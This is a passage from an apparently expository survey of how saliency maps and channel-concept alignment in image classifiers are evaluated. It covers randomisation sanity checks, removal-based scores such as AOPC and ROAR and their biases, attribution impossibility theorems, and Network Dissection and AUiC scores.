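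The Grad-CAM maps of the deeper networks had only 3 by 3 values for images of 28 by 28 pixels. Ignesti and colleagues therefore retrained the two larger networks on images enlarged to 112 by 112 pixels. The best accuracies at this size were 99.74 per cent on MNIST and 95.01 per cent on Fashion-MNIST. Judging by eye, they found that the new maps resembled the digits and garments more closely.

The loss rewards this resemblance, so the resemblance is only weak evidence that the network now relies on the digit's shape. The network could have learned to reproduce the average digit in its last activation maps while still using other features to classify. Ignesti and colleagues also point out that using a single prototype means assuming that all members of a class have a similar layout. This is roughly true of centred digits, but an average of photographs of cats in different poses would be blurred.

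## Why saliency maps are hard to compare

Two saliency methods can give different maps for the same prediction, so a user has to decide which to rely on. The easiest way to choose is to look at the maps. One that marks a cat's ears and whiskers seems better than one that marks specks of carpet.

People judge saliency maps mainly by how plausible they look, but nobody knows the correct map for a real network, since anyone who already knew which pixels mattered wouldn't need a map. A map can also look plausible simply because it traces the image, even if it depends very little on the network. If these claims are true, a plausible map is no evidence that the method that produced it works.

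### Maps from randomised networks

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on the network. They reasoned that a map can help someone find faults in a network only if it changes when the network changes. In one test, they replaced the learned weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting from the top, and recomputed the map after each step until no learned weights were left. In another, they randomised a single layer and kept the rest. They used Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, and smaller networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

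They compared the new maps with the original in four ways. Two were Spearman rank correlations, one using the signed scores and the other their absolute values. This correlation is 1 if both maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The other two were the structural similarity index, which compares local patterns of light and dark, and a correlation between the directions of the edges in the two maps.

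Maps from the plain gradient and from Grad-CAM changed, so Adebayo and colleagues counted these methods as passing. Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. But the result depends partly on how similarity between maps is measured. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM's maps had about as high a structural similarity as those of the two methods that failed.

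In integrated gradients and gradient × input maps for a photograph of a junco, the shape of the bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. The rank correlation with the original maps stayed high for absolute values but fell to zero for signed values almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

For example, suppose an image has four black pixels with a value of 0 and four white pixels with a value of 1. Gradient × input is zero at every black pixel, whatever the network computes. If the gradients at the white pixels are 1, 1, −1 and −1 before randomisation and 1, −1, 1 and −1 afterwards, the absolute values of the two maps are identical, so both maps show the same white shape and their rank correlation is 1. With the signs included, the rank correlation is 0.

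In the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Maps from the gradient and SmoothGrad changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Maps from integrated gradients and gradient × input changed mainly in sign, and Adebayo and colleagues think an analyst could mistake them for legitimate explanations.

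They also explained why an untrained network can produce a recognisable picture. Their example was a network with one 3 by 3 filter, followed by ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering it are active. Inside an area of uniform colour, the same positions are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern changes and so does the gradient. The map therefore shows edges, whatever the filter's weights are. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

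So some maps reflect the image more than the network. But passing these tests proves little, because a method that generated random noise from the network's weights would pass both. Its maps would change whenever the weights did.

### The reply that the task confounds the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a map can stay the same for a good reason when a trained network is replaced with a random one. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so the digit may be a reasonable thing to mark for either network. ImageNet photographs may have the same problem, since many show a single object in the centre.

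In causal terms, the task is a confounder. It determines what the trained network has learned and also which images the researchers use for the test. To isolate the effect of the network on the map of an image x, Yona and Greenfeld average over tasks:

Effect(x) = Σ_t Pr(t | x) × [S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)]

S(x; M_t) is the map for a network trained on task t, and S(x; M′) is the map for the random network. Pr(t | x) is the probability that the image came from task t.

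In their first experiment, they deleted the bottom half of a digit with probability 1/2 and trained a network to recognise whether the digit was complete. If this task and ordinary digit recognition are equally likely, a complete digit comes from the new task with probability 1/3 and from the ordinary one with probability 2/3. For Guided Backpropagation, the difference between the trained and random networks was close to zero on the ordinary task, as Adebayo and colleagues found, but clearly not zero on the new task, so the average effect across the two tasks isn't zero.

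The next experiment added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to identify what had been added and another to identify the digit, both with 99 per cent accuracy. In the example maps, both the gradient and Guided Backpropagation marked the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

The last experiment used pairs of small ImageNet photographs. One photograph came from five classes, such as espresso or banana, that determined the label, and the other came from five irrelevant classes, such as baboon or payphone. The maps for a ResNet-18 trained on this task marked only the relevant photograph. Maps for a random ResNet-18, and for one trained only on ordinary ImageNet labels, marked both.

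These experiments refute the strong claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the network. They don't make its maps of ordinary photographs more useful, because a viewer still can't tell from them whether the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld compared only two methods and judged the maps by eye. They conclude that the randomisation test may be too weak to distinguish between methods, since both passed their version of it.

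### Tasks with a known answer

The same experiments partly overcome the lack of a correct map. The researchers designed each task so that a network could be accurate only by attending to one object and ignoring the other. They could therefore say which object a correct map should mark. Other benchmarks, such as CLEVR-XAI and FunnyBirds, also use synthetic data.

Designing a task around a planted object doesn't guarantee that the network uses the object as intended. The network for paired photographs had a test accuracy of only about 77 per cent, and it may sometimes have relied on the irrelevant picture. In those cases, a map that marked only the relevant picture would have been wrong.

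Results on simple tasks may also not carry over to complex ones. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) describes an early attempt to get correct maps by generating images from rules, like those in tests of visual reasoning. This worked only with very simple models, and the results did not resemble those for more complex models and data.

### Removing the marked pixels

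Most comparisons therefore avoid the need for a correct map. If a map has found the important pixels, destroying them should lower the class score quickly. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, turned this into a score. They ranked the regions of an image by importance, replaced them one after another with random colours, starting with the most important, and recorded the class score after each step. The result is the area over the perturbation curve, averaged over all images:

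AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ_k [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], for k from 0 to L

f is the class score, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements and L is their total number. If the score falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and then to 0.3, the AOPC is (0 + 0.3 + 0.6)/3 = 0.30. If another map's ranking lowers it only to 0.8 and then 0.6, the AOPC is 0.13.

Samek and colleagues used 5,040 images from each of three datasets and replaced 100 regions of 9 by 9 pixels in each image, or 15.7 per cent of the image. They compared LRP, the gradient, and deconvolution, an older method that projects activations back to the pixels. LRP scored highest on all three datasets and deconvolution came second. All five researchers had helped to develop LRP, though they point out that the score doesn't depend on LRP's rule for conserving relevance.

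Samek and colleagues attribute the gradient's low scores partly to the fact that it measures sensitivity to small changes rather than how much each region contributes. On one dataset, SUN397, the gradient did worse than a random ordering. The classifier had been trained on a different collection of photographs, and they suggest that its gradients were unreliable on unfamiliar images.

That explanation raises a problem for the test. As with the perturbation methods, the score may fall because the altered photograph is unfamiliar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be by replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent, but new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way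 reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information needed for the task was still there, so the original network had failed mainly because the images were unlike those it was trained on.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues built a benchmark on this observation and called it ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

1. Compute a saliency map for every image in the training and test sets.
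2. Replace the highest-scoring 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the method has identified informative pixels.

They tested 18 variants of saliency methods on ImageNet, Birdsnap and Food 101, and trained five networks for each combination of method, dataset and percentage, 1,350 in total. They also added two controls that don't use the network, a random choice of pixels and an edge detector.

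The gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than the random choice on every dataset and at every percentage. They were also no better than the edge detector. The three methods hardly differed: with 90 per cent of the pixels removed, the best and worst were 3.62 to 5.17 percentage points apart, depending on the dataset.

SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the image, also did worse than the random choice, although Hooker and colleagues note that people often prefer such averaged maps because they look less noisy. Two related methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance over the noisy copies.

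The sign of the scores explains part of this difference. If three pixels score 3, 1 and −4, removing them from highest to lowest score leaves the −4 pixel until last, although it has the strongest effect. Squaring the scores gives 9, 1 and 16, so that pixel is removed first. Squaring alone made the basic methods slightly better than random, so most of the gain remains unexplained.

ROAR requires a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) reports results for eight methods on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, because the number of retrainings made ImageNet impractical. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) uses CIFAR-10 for the same reason.

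Retraining also changes what the test measures. Hooker and colleagues illustrated ROAR with artificial data in which only four of 16 features carried information about the label, while all 16 shared a random disturbance. They removed the features in the worst order, with the uninformative ones first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but when they retrained the model it didn't fall until all 12 uninformative features were gone, which they count as the correct result.

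But the least-squares model used here can estimate the shared disturbance from the uninformative features and subtract it. The original model therefore probably relied on those features, and the test without retraining correctly showed this. ROAR measures how much a network could still learn about the label from the remaining pixels, which may differ from how much the original network used the removed pixels.

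Redundancy causes a similar discrepancy. If either of two patches is enough to recognise a cat, removing one leaves the accuracy unchanged, even if the original network used only that one. Hooker and colleagues accept this limitation and measure accuracy with several percentages of the input removed, hoping to see a sudden fall when the last copy of the information disappears.

The positions of the removed pixels can also give the retrained network a cue, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. If a method removed exactly the pixels of each bird, the retrained network might still recognise the species from the silhouette, so a precise map would score poorly.

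### The advantage of blurred maps

In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found a more general bias. They first compared two ways of removing pixels from bird photographs, neither of which used information about any network. One removed scattered random pixels and the other removed a single random rectangle of the same area. The table gives the percentage accuracy after retraining.

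| Share of pixels removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6 | 65.9 |
| 30% | 72.7 | 43.8 |
| 50% | 71.0 | 28.2 |
| 70% | 67.7 | 17.1 |
| 90% | 62.0 | 5.3 |

A network can largely make up for scattered missing pixels because they resemble their neighbours, but removing a rectangle can remove a whole head. ROAR would therefore score the rectangle as a much better explanation, although neither choice of pixels contains any information about a network.

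Song and colleagues then blurred saliency maps before running the benchmark. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network, which they prove using the data processing inequality. Yet blurring lowered the average accuracy, and so improved the ROAR result, in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets. Another filter, which replaces each value with the largest value nearby, improved 74. On ROAD, a variant of the benchmark designed to reduce such distortions, the two filters improved 78 and 76 of 81 comparisons. Some of the individual differences were small, and the results for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already smooth, were inconclusive.

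They also give an example in which processing destroys all the information in a map and still improves its result. An image has two pixels, and the label equals the value of the first. The map is (2, 1) or (1, 2), depending on which pixel is more important to the network. The processing replaces both scores with their sum, 3, then subtracts a small amount from the second, so the new map always ranks the first pixel higher. Removing that pixel makes the label unpredictable, so the new map gets a perfect result even though it no longer depends on the network.

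This bias may explain part of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues observed that these methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread more widely over the image. The bias explains less well why the gradient and integrated gradients did worse than random pixels, since those were scattered too.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* describes the same effect. Grad-CAM scored slightly better on ROAR than the paper's own method, and smoothing that method's maps removed the difference.

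### How reliable the scores are

Even without retraining, removal scores involve choices that can change the ranking of methods. Tomsett and colleagues studied these scores with one convolutional network, which classified CIFAR-10 photographs with 86 per cent accuracy. They used four saliency methods, including SHAP and gradient × input, and an edge detector as a control.

They computed the AOPC by removing the most important pixels first, and again by removing the least important first. In the second case, the class score should fall slowly if the map is good. A third measure, called faithfulness, changes one pixel at a time and correlates the change in the class score with the pixel's importance. They replaced pixels with either the average colour or random colours.

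The replacement colour changed the ranking. When the most important pixels were removed first, gradient × input ranked first if they were replaced with the average colour, and SHAP ranked first if they were replaced with random colours. The order of removal mattered even more. When the least important pixels were removed first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, SHAP was third and gradient × input was last.

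Tomsett and colleagues suggest two reasons for this reversal. An edge detector gives low scores to large areas of one colour, and replacing these areas with the average colour destroys little that the network needs. SHAP and gradient × input also give some pixels negative scores, and this procedure removes those pixels first. On the 1,600 images about which the network was least confident, both methods again did better than a random ordering.

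They also asked whether a measure ranks the methods in the same order from one image to the next. Krippendorff's α answers this with a number:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

α is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and 0 if the rankings are no more alike than random ones. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The table gives α for the four saliency methods without the edge detector, with 100 pixels removed for the two AOPC measures.

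| Measure | Average colour | Random colours |
|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most important first | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least important first | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Faithfulness | 0.04 | 0.09 |

An α of 0.37 means that the rankings differed between images 63 per cent as much as they would by chance. A method that ranks higher on average may therefore give the worse map for the image a user cares about. The measures also gave inconsistent results. For maps from the same method, the correlation between faithfulness and the AOPC with the most important pixels first ranged from 0 for SHAP to 0.34 for the gradient.

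Tomsett and colleagues warn that these figures come from one network and one dataset, so they show that such measures can be unreliable, but not that they always are. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study with breast MRI scans, lists similar factors that affect the measures: the size of the removed regions, what replaces them, and whether the evaluation tracks confidence in the predicted class or the true class.

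### Different meanings of faithfulness

Better measurement would not remove all of this disagreement, because the criteria measure different things. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines three common ones. Sufficiency measures how much the score drops when only the features in the explanation are kept, so a small drop is good. Comprehensiveness measures how much the score drops when those features are deleted, so a large drop is good. Infidelity measures how far the output changes predicted by the importance scores are from the real changes when the input is perturbed.

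They prove that any two of these criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. A made-up cat detector shows how this happens for the first two. It adds 0.6 to its score if at least one ear is visible and 0.4 if the tail is visible, so a photograph with both ears and the tail scores 1. One explanation highlights the left ear and another highlights the tail.

| Explanation | Loss if only this part remains | Loss if this part is deleted |
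|---|---|---|
| Left ear | 0.4 | 0 |
| Tail | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The two criteria rank the left ear and the tail differently, and both rankings are correct. The ear ranks higher on sufficiency because it preserves more of the score on its own. It ranks lower on comprehensiveness because removing it reduces the score less than removing the tail does, since the right ear is still there.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring an explanation that "accurately represents the model's behaviour" is incomplete. One must also decide what the explanation claims about the model, which comparisons are relevant to that claim, and how to combine them. They think the setting in which an explanation is used can justify some of these decisions, and they work through the example of the notices that American lenders must send to rejected applicants. Saliency maps for images rarely have such a defined purpose,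 so the decisions are harder to justify.

### What a theorem rules out

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) start by asking how the output changes if one feature moves slightly from its current value. Whether a classifier uses a watermark on an X-ray is a question of this kind.

Their main theorem concerns methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete, in the sense of Sundararajan and colleagues, if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, for a model that adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the same score it would get from its own function alone.

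Even with a single feature, a complete method's score doesn't show how the output would respond to a small change in the feature, because the score depends on the total change from the baseline. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the present value is 1. One model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1 over this range. Another's rises from 0 to 1.5 as the feature reaches 0.75, then falls to 1. Every complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both models, since both outputs rise by 1 in total. But a small increase in the feature from its present value would raise the first model's output and lower the second's.

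Bilodeau and colleagues frame the general result as a statistical test. A user who sees only the importance scores must decide which of two local behaviours a model has, such as being sensitive or insensitive to a feature. A user who ignores the scores and answers "sensitive" with a probability of 0.3 is right 30 per cent of the time for sensitive models and 70 per cent of the time for insensitive ones, and these rates add up to 100 per cent. They prove that no way of reading the scores can guarantee a higher total across all the models in question.

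It rests on two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user asks about. A black baseline meets this condition for a pixel that isn't nearly black.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with many different piecewise linear shapes elsewhere. Networks with ReLU units meet it if they are reasonably large.

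The theorem covers the worst-case model, so integrated gradients could still be informative about many actual networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied average performance, in theory for a family of polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. They report that these methods can fail on average too. They cite a study of clinical trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem shows that this inference isn't valid in general.

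Most saliency methods give the right answer for a linear model. For infinitesimally small changes to the input, the plain gradient does too, contrary to the common view that integrated gradients are more reliable. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. For example, one can find out whether a watermark matters by varying it many times and recording the output. This answers one question about one feature at a time, so it can't replace a map for someone who doesn't yet know what to test.

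*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels usually are. Its detailed results concern boosted trees, random forests and the lasso, a form of linear regression, so they give little evidence of how severe the problem is for image networks.

### Comparisons across networks

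Most of the evidence so far comes from convolutional networks. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers, called a token. In every layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token with a weighted mixture of the others. Many transformers base the final decision on an extra class token that does not correspond to any position in the image. Grad-CAM was designed for networks in which the class score is close to a weighted sum of averaged activation maps, which is not the case in these transformers.

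In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 saliency methods on eight networks under the same conditions. They measured faithfulness, robustness to small image changes, agreement with the object's position, how concentrated the maps are, and computing time. They conclude that rankings of the methods on convolutional networks do not reliably transfer to transformers. By their count, seven of the eight networks are transformer variants, so the comparison seems to include only one convolutional network.

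Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++ agreed best with the boxes people had drawn around objects, both on the convolutional network and on most transformers. They did poorly on networks with linear attention, a form of attention that needs less computation. When Nishankar and colleagues used exact outlines instead of boxes, they found that much of the two methods' advantage came from the measure reaching its upper limit. If a box covers 70 per cent of a photograph, even a randomly placed peak falls inside it 70 per cent of the time.

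How well a saliency map matches the object is also a doubtful standard, because the network may have used the background. The same problem applied to Grad-CAM's boxes. Samek and colleagues add that the network may even have relied on the absence of something from the image.

Attention rollout, a method for transformers, multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to trace how much each patch contributes to the class token. Its maps were the most consistent under small changes to the image but located objects poorly. Stability alone is easy to achieve, since a method that returned the same map for every image would be perfectly stable. Rollout and another attention-based method worked on only one of the seven transformer variants, because the others lack the table of attention weights that these methods need.

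This benchmark's faithfulness measure, which correlates importance scores with changes in the output, hardly distinguished between the methods. Tomsett and colleagues found a different problem, in which measures separated the methods but ranked them in conflicting orders.

On convolutional networks, one ordering does recur, with Grad-CAM doing clearly better than integrated gradients in both of the later ROAR studies on CIFAR-10. The first study compared eight methods, and only Grad-CAM and the paper's own methods stood out. In the second, networks retrained without the pixels chosen by integrated gradients kept their original accuracy until 70 per cent of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM also scores well at locating objects. But ROAR and the box-based tests of object location share a bias towards smooth, compact maps, whatever those maps reveal about the network.

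Users can't rely on a published ranking to choose a saliency method for a particular network. Tomsett and colleagues advise running the reliability checks on one's own model and data, and using several measures. The randomisation test takes little compute, so it is practical to include. A method that fails it on the user's images is unsuitable for finding faults in that network, however good its maps look.

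## Measuring how well channels match concepts

If a channel seems to detect wheels, researchers can measure how well its activation map matches outlines that people have drawn around the wheels in photographs. By doing this for every channel, they can compare whole layers and networks. Saliency maps for real networks can't be checked this way because nobody can draw the correct map.

### Network Dissection

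Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, introduced the method that most later work builds on, and assembled the Broden images for it. They score each channel in three steps:

1. Enlarge the channel's activation maps to the size of the annotations, and turn them into masks by keeping the highest 0.5 per cent of activations across all images, as Fong and Vedaldi later did.
2. For each concept, compute one IoU for the whole dataset by adding up the areas over the images before dividing.
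3. Name the channel after the concept with the highest IoU, provided that this exceeds 0.04.

A channel that passes counts as a detector. A layer's score is the number of different concepts its channels detect ("unique detectors"), so ten channels that detect dogs add only one to the score.

The cut-off of 0.04 is harder to meet for large concepts than for small ones. If a concept covers 1 per cent of the total image area, a mask that covers 0.5 per cent needs only 12 per cent of its own area on the concept to pass. If the concept covers 10 per cent, the mask needs 81 per cent, and if the concept covers 12.5 per cent or more, the mask can't pass even if it lies entirely inside the concept. A "detector" of a small concept may therefore be active mostly on other things. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

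To check the automatic names, Bau and colleagues showed people 15 strongly activating image patches per channel and asked whether a phrase described most of them. The channels came from an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, and the test covered only those for which people had already agreed on a description. In the last convolutional layer, 194 of 256 channels met this condition. Raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic names for these channels, compared with 91 per cent of the descriptions people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 per cent. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the study, breaks these figures down by type of concept. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted the automatic name for 75 per cent of object channels but only 39 per cent of texture channels.

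### Rotating a layer

Bau and colleagues tested the then-common view that a random mixture of channels is just as easy to interpret as a single channel. They rotated the axes of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, replacing its 256 channels with 256 random weighted sums chosen so that all distances between activation lists stayed the same.

For example, if a layer has two channels, and a head produces the values (1, 0) and a wheel (0, 1), each channel has one meaning. After a 45-degree rotation, the head produces (0.71, 0.71) and the wheel (−0.71, 0.71), so the second channel has the same value for both. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer could rotate the values back before using them.

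The full rotation reduced the number of unique detectors by 80 per cent, and smaller rotations reduced it less. Zhou and colleagues found a drop in two other networks, testing ten random rotations of each. When they retrained the upper layers of a network, accuracy was 51.7 per cent with rotated activations and 51.9 per cent with unrotated ones.

Training had therefore aligned some channels with concepts, although the task didn't require it. This is good evidence against the view that all directions match concepts equally well. It doesn't show that single channels match them best, and the k-means directions of Klindt and colleagues scored higher than channels on a different measure.

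### How training changes the count

In AlexNet, the detectors in the first two layers were mostly for colours and textures, and the last layer had more detectors for objects and parts. Networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet's objects, perhaps because recognising a kitchen requires recognising several objects.

Zhou and colleagues ranked the architectures by number of unique detectors, with ResNet first, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. But these networks have different numbers of channels, and VGG came first when Zhou and colleagues divided each network's count by its number of channels. When Bau and colleagues tripled the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer to 768 channels, many more detectors appeared while accuracy stayed about the same. Increasing the width further to 1,024 or 2,048 channels added few new concepts.

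Networks trained without human labels had many texture detectors and few object detectors. One trained to colour grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its input had no colour. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy from about 50.0 to 50.5 per cent but clearly reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for training to rotate a layer's axes.

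Channel labels also have to be checked again after retraining, because a channel can come to detect a different concept. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an ImageNet network on scenes, only 139 of the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer kept their concept. One channel switched from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls.

### From a count to an area

Losch and colleagues wanted a score that runs from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect match. Network Dissection can count every channel in a layer as a detector even if each has an IoU only just over 0.04. It also sets its thresholds to keep a fixed 0.5 per cent of activations, which is a problem for channels with unusual activations, such as those in Losch and colleagues' unsupervised bottleneck, which output only 0 or 1. If such a channel outputs 1 at a tenth of the positions, a threshold can keep that tenth or nothing, but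 not 0.5 per cent. With its default settings, Network Dissection found concepts for only 4 of 25 channels in one such bottleneck, while Losch and colleagues' method found concepts for 20.

Their Area Under inspectability Curve (AUiC) starts from a different measure of overlap, the alignment mIoU. For a mask M and an outline L, it is

½ × [ Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L| + Σ|M′ ∩ L′| / Σ|M′ ∪ L′| ]

M′ and L′ are the areas outside the mask and outside the outline, |·| is the number of pixels, and the sums run over all images. The first fraction is the ordinary IoU, and the second is the IoU of the two outside areas.

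For each channel-concept pair, Losch and colleagues search for the activation threshold that gives the highest alignment mIoU. They then assign each channel the concept with the highest mIoU, m. Several channels may receive the same concept.

To summarise a layer of K channels, they count the share of channels with an m of at least ξ, and average this share over all cut-offs ξ from 0.5 to 1:

AUiC = (2/K) × Σ_k ∫ [m_k ≥ ξ] dξ, for ξ from 0.5 to 1

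The square bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A channel with m = 0.9 meets the condition for every cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9, so its integral is 0.4. In general, the integral is m − 0.5, or 0 if m is below 0.5. AUiC is therefore the average of 2(m − 0.5) over the channels, where a channel with m below 0.5 contributes 0. Three channels at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 contribute 0, 0.2 and 0.8, which gives an AUiC of 0.33.

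The lower limit of 0.5 excludes trivial matches. If a concept covers a share p of the total area, an empty mask has an alignment mIoU of (1 − p)/2 and a mask that covers everything has p/2. Both are below 0.5, so a channel needs real overlap with a concept to contribute.

### Small concepts

The second fraction in the alignment mIoU corrects a bias against small concepts. Suppose hair covers 4 pixels of a 100-pixel image and painted surfaces cover 40. A channel trained to detect hair marks 2 of the hair pixels and 2 others, so its IoU with hair is 2/6, or 0.33. But if any threshold is allowed, one low enough for the mask to fill the image gives an IoU of 0.40 with "painted", so the channel would be labelled "painted" instead of "hair".

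The full mask has an alignment mIoU of only 0.20 for "painted", because no pixel lies outside the mask. Hair scores 0.65, the average of 0.33 and 94/98.

Losch and colleagues found the same pattern in their supervised bottleneck, where they knew what each channel should detect. With plain IoU, the best match for the hair channel was "torso", followed by "painted", although "painted" covers more than ten times as many pixels per image as hair. With the alignment mIoU, the best matches were "person" (0.57) and "hair" (0.55). The channels for lamp shades and wood matched their intended concepts.

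The correction improves the choice of name more than it helps small concepts in the final score. A channel's contribution, 2(m − 0.5), equals its IoU plus the IoU of the outside areas, minus 1. For a small concept, the outside areas nearly coincide, so the contribution is close to the plain IoU, and in the example it is 0.29. If the concept covered half the image and the mask again missed two pixels and wrongly included two others, the contribution would be 0.85. The same number of wrong pixels therefore still lowers the contribution much more for a small concept. A score of 0.55 for hair contributes only 0.10 to AUiC.

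### The stability score

AUiC uses only the best threshold for each channel, and a channel that matches "wheel" well at that threshold may match it badly at others. For example, it might respond strongly to wheels and weakly to road signs, so that only a high threshold separates them. Losch and colleagues accept that such a channel can count as inspectable, but they score its stability separately.

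To compute stability, they keep each channel's assigned concept, average the alignment mIoU over all thresholds instead of taking the maximum, compute the area again, and divide it by AUiC. For example, a channel with an alignment mIoU of 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.6 at four equally spaced thresholds has an average of 0.65, instead of a maximum of 0.9. Its contribution to the area falls from 0.8 to 0.3, so a layer made up of such channels would have a stability of 0.38.

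### Scores for the two kinds of bottleneck

Losch and colleagues computed AUiC with three sets of annotations. The first covers the 729 Broden concepts that remain after excluding scenes. The second covers the 19 Cityscapes classes that the networks learn to label. For the third, Cityscapes-Parts, they annotated 100 street scenes with 40 more specific concepts, such as headlights, cobbled road and tree trunks.

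On Broden, the supervised bottlenecks did best at every position. They raised AUiC from less than 0.05 in the original networks to as much as 0.2 in the late layers. Even with a concept label for every channel, AUiC was still much closer to 0 than to 1. The test was hard because the bottleneck's 70 concepts include many small parts, such as eyebrows and door mirrors.

On the Cityscapes classes, the unsupervised bottlenecks raised AUiC from 0.05 to nearly 0.6 at stage 4 and from 0.1 to 0.6 in the late layers. At stage 3, only the supervised bottlenecks improved on the original network. Losch and colleagues suggest that representations at such an early stage may have to be distributed.

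The table shows the stability scores, averaged over the annotation sets.

| | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Pyramid module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.034 | 0.077 | 0.099 |
| Supervised bottleneck | 0.047 | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| Unsupervised bottleneck | 0.938 | 0.945 | 0.947 |

The high values in the last row follow almost entirely from the design. If a channel outputs only 0 or 1, every threshold in between produces the same mask, so the channel would be as stable with an alignment mIoU of 0.55 as with 0.95. Stability does show that the channel has no weak responses to other concepts, which helps someone inspecting it. When Losch and colleagues applied softmax to a supervised bottleneck, stability doubled to 0.20 but AUiC fell by two thirds, to 0.07.

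### What else can raise or lower AUiC

AUiC is an average over channels, so removing poor channels raises it. A layer of 1,000 channels in which 20 have an alignment mIoU of 0.9 and the rest contribute nothing would have an AUiC of 0.016, while the same 20 channels on their own would score 0.8. This may explain part of the gap between a bottleneck with a few dozen channels and an original layer with 1,024. A shorter list helps a person who has to go through every channel, but someone who can sort the channels by score may find the same 20 in either layer.

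Duplicate channels don't lower the AUiC either. If every channel in a layer marked the road perfectly, the layer would have an AUiC of 1, although Network Dissection would count only one unique detector. Each measure corrects a weakness of the other, since the count favours wide layers and AUiC, as an average, favours narrow ones.

Both depend on the available annotations. A channel that responded perfectly to puddles would score badly if nobody had outlined puddles. The names can be wrong even when the right label exists. In one supervised bottleneck, the method of Losch and colleagues named the arm channel "torso", although Cityscapes-Parts includes arms. It did better than Network Dissection on the eye and ear channels, although the dataset has no labels for eyes or ears. It assigned both channels to "head", while Network Dissection assigned them to "leg" and "torso".

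With 100 images, chance also affects the scores. Three of the 40 concepts in Cityscapes-Parts appear in ten images or fewer. For each channel, the method picks the best of the 40 concepts, using the best threshold for each, and reports the score on the same images, which tends to overstate the match. Choosing the concept and threshold on half of the images and scoring on the other half would remove most of this bias.

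In *Semantic Bottleneck Layers*, a shorter account of the same project, Losch, Fritz and Schiele used only 11 roughly annotated images with 38 concepts. Their supervised bottlenecks raised AUiC on street-scene parts from under 0.1 to over 0.3, but did not consistently beat the original network on the Cityscapes classes. In the 2021 paper, supervised bottlenecks beat the original network on every dataset. The bottlenecks and their training also differed, so the change in annotations can't fully explain the different results, but small differences between such scores deserve little weight.

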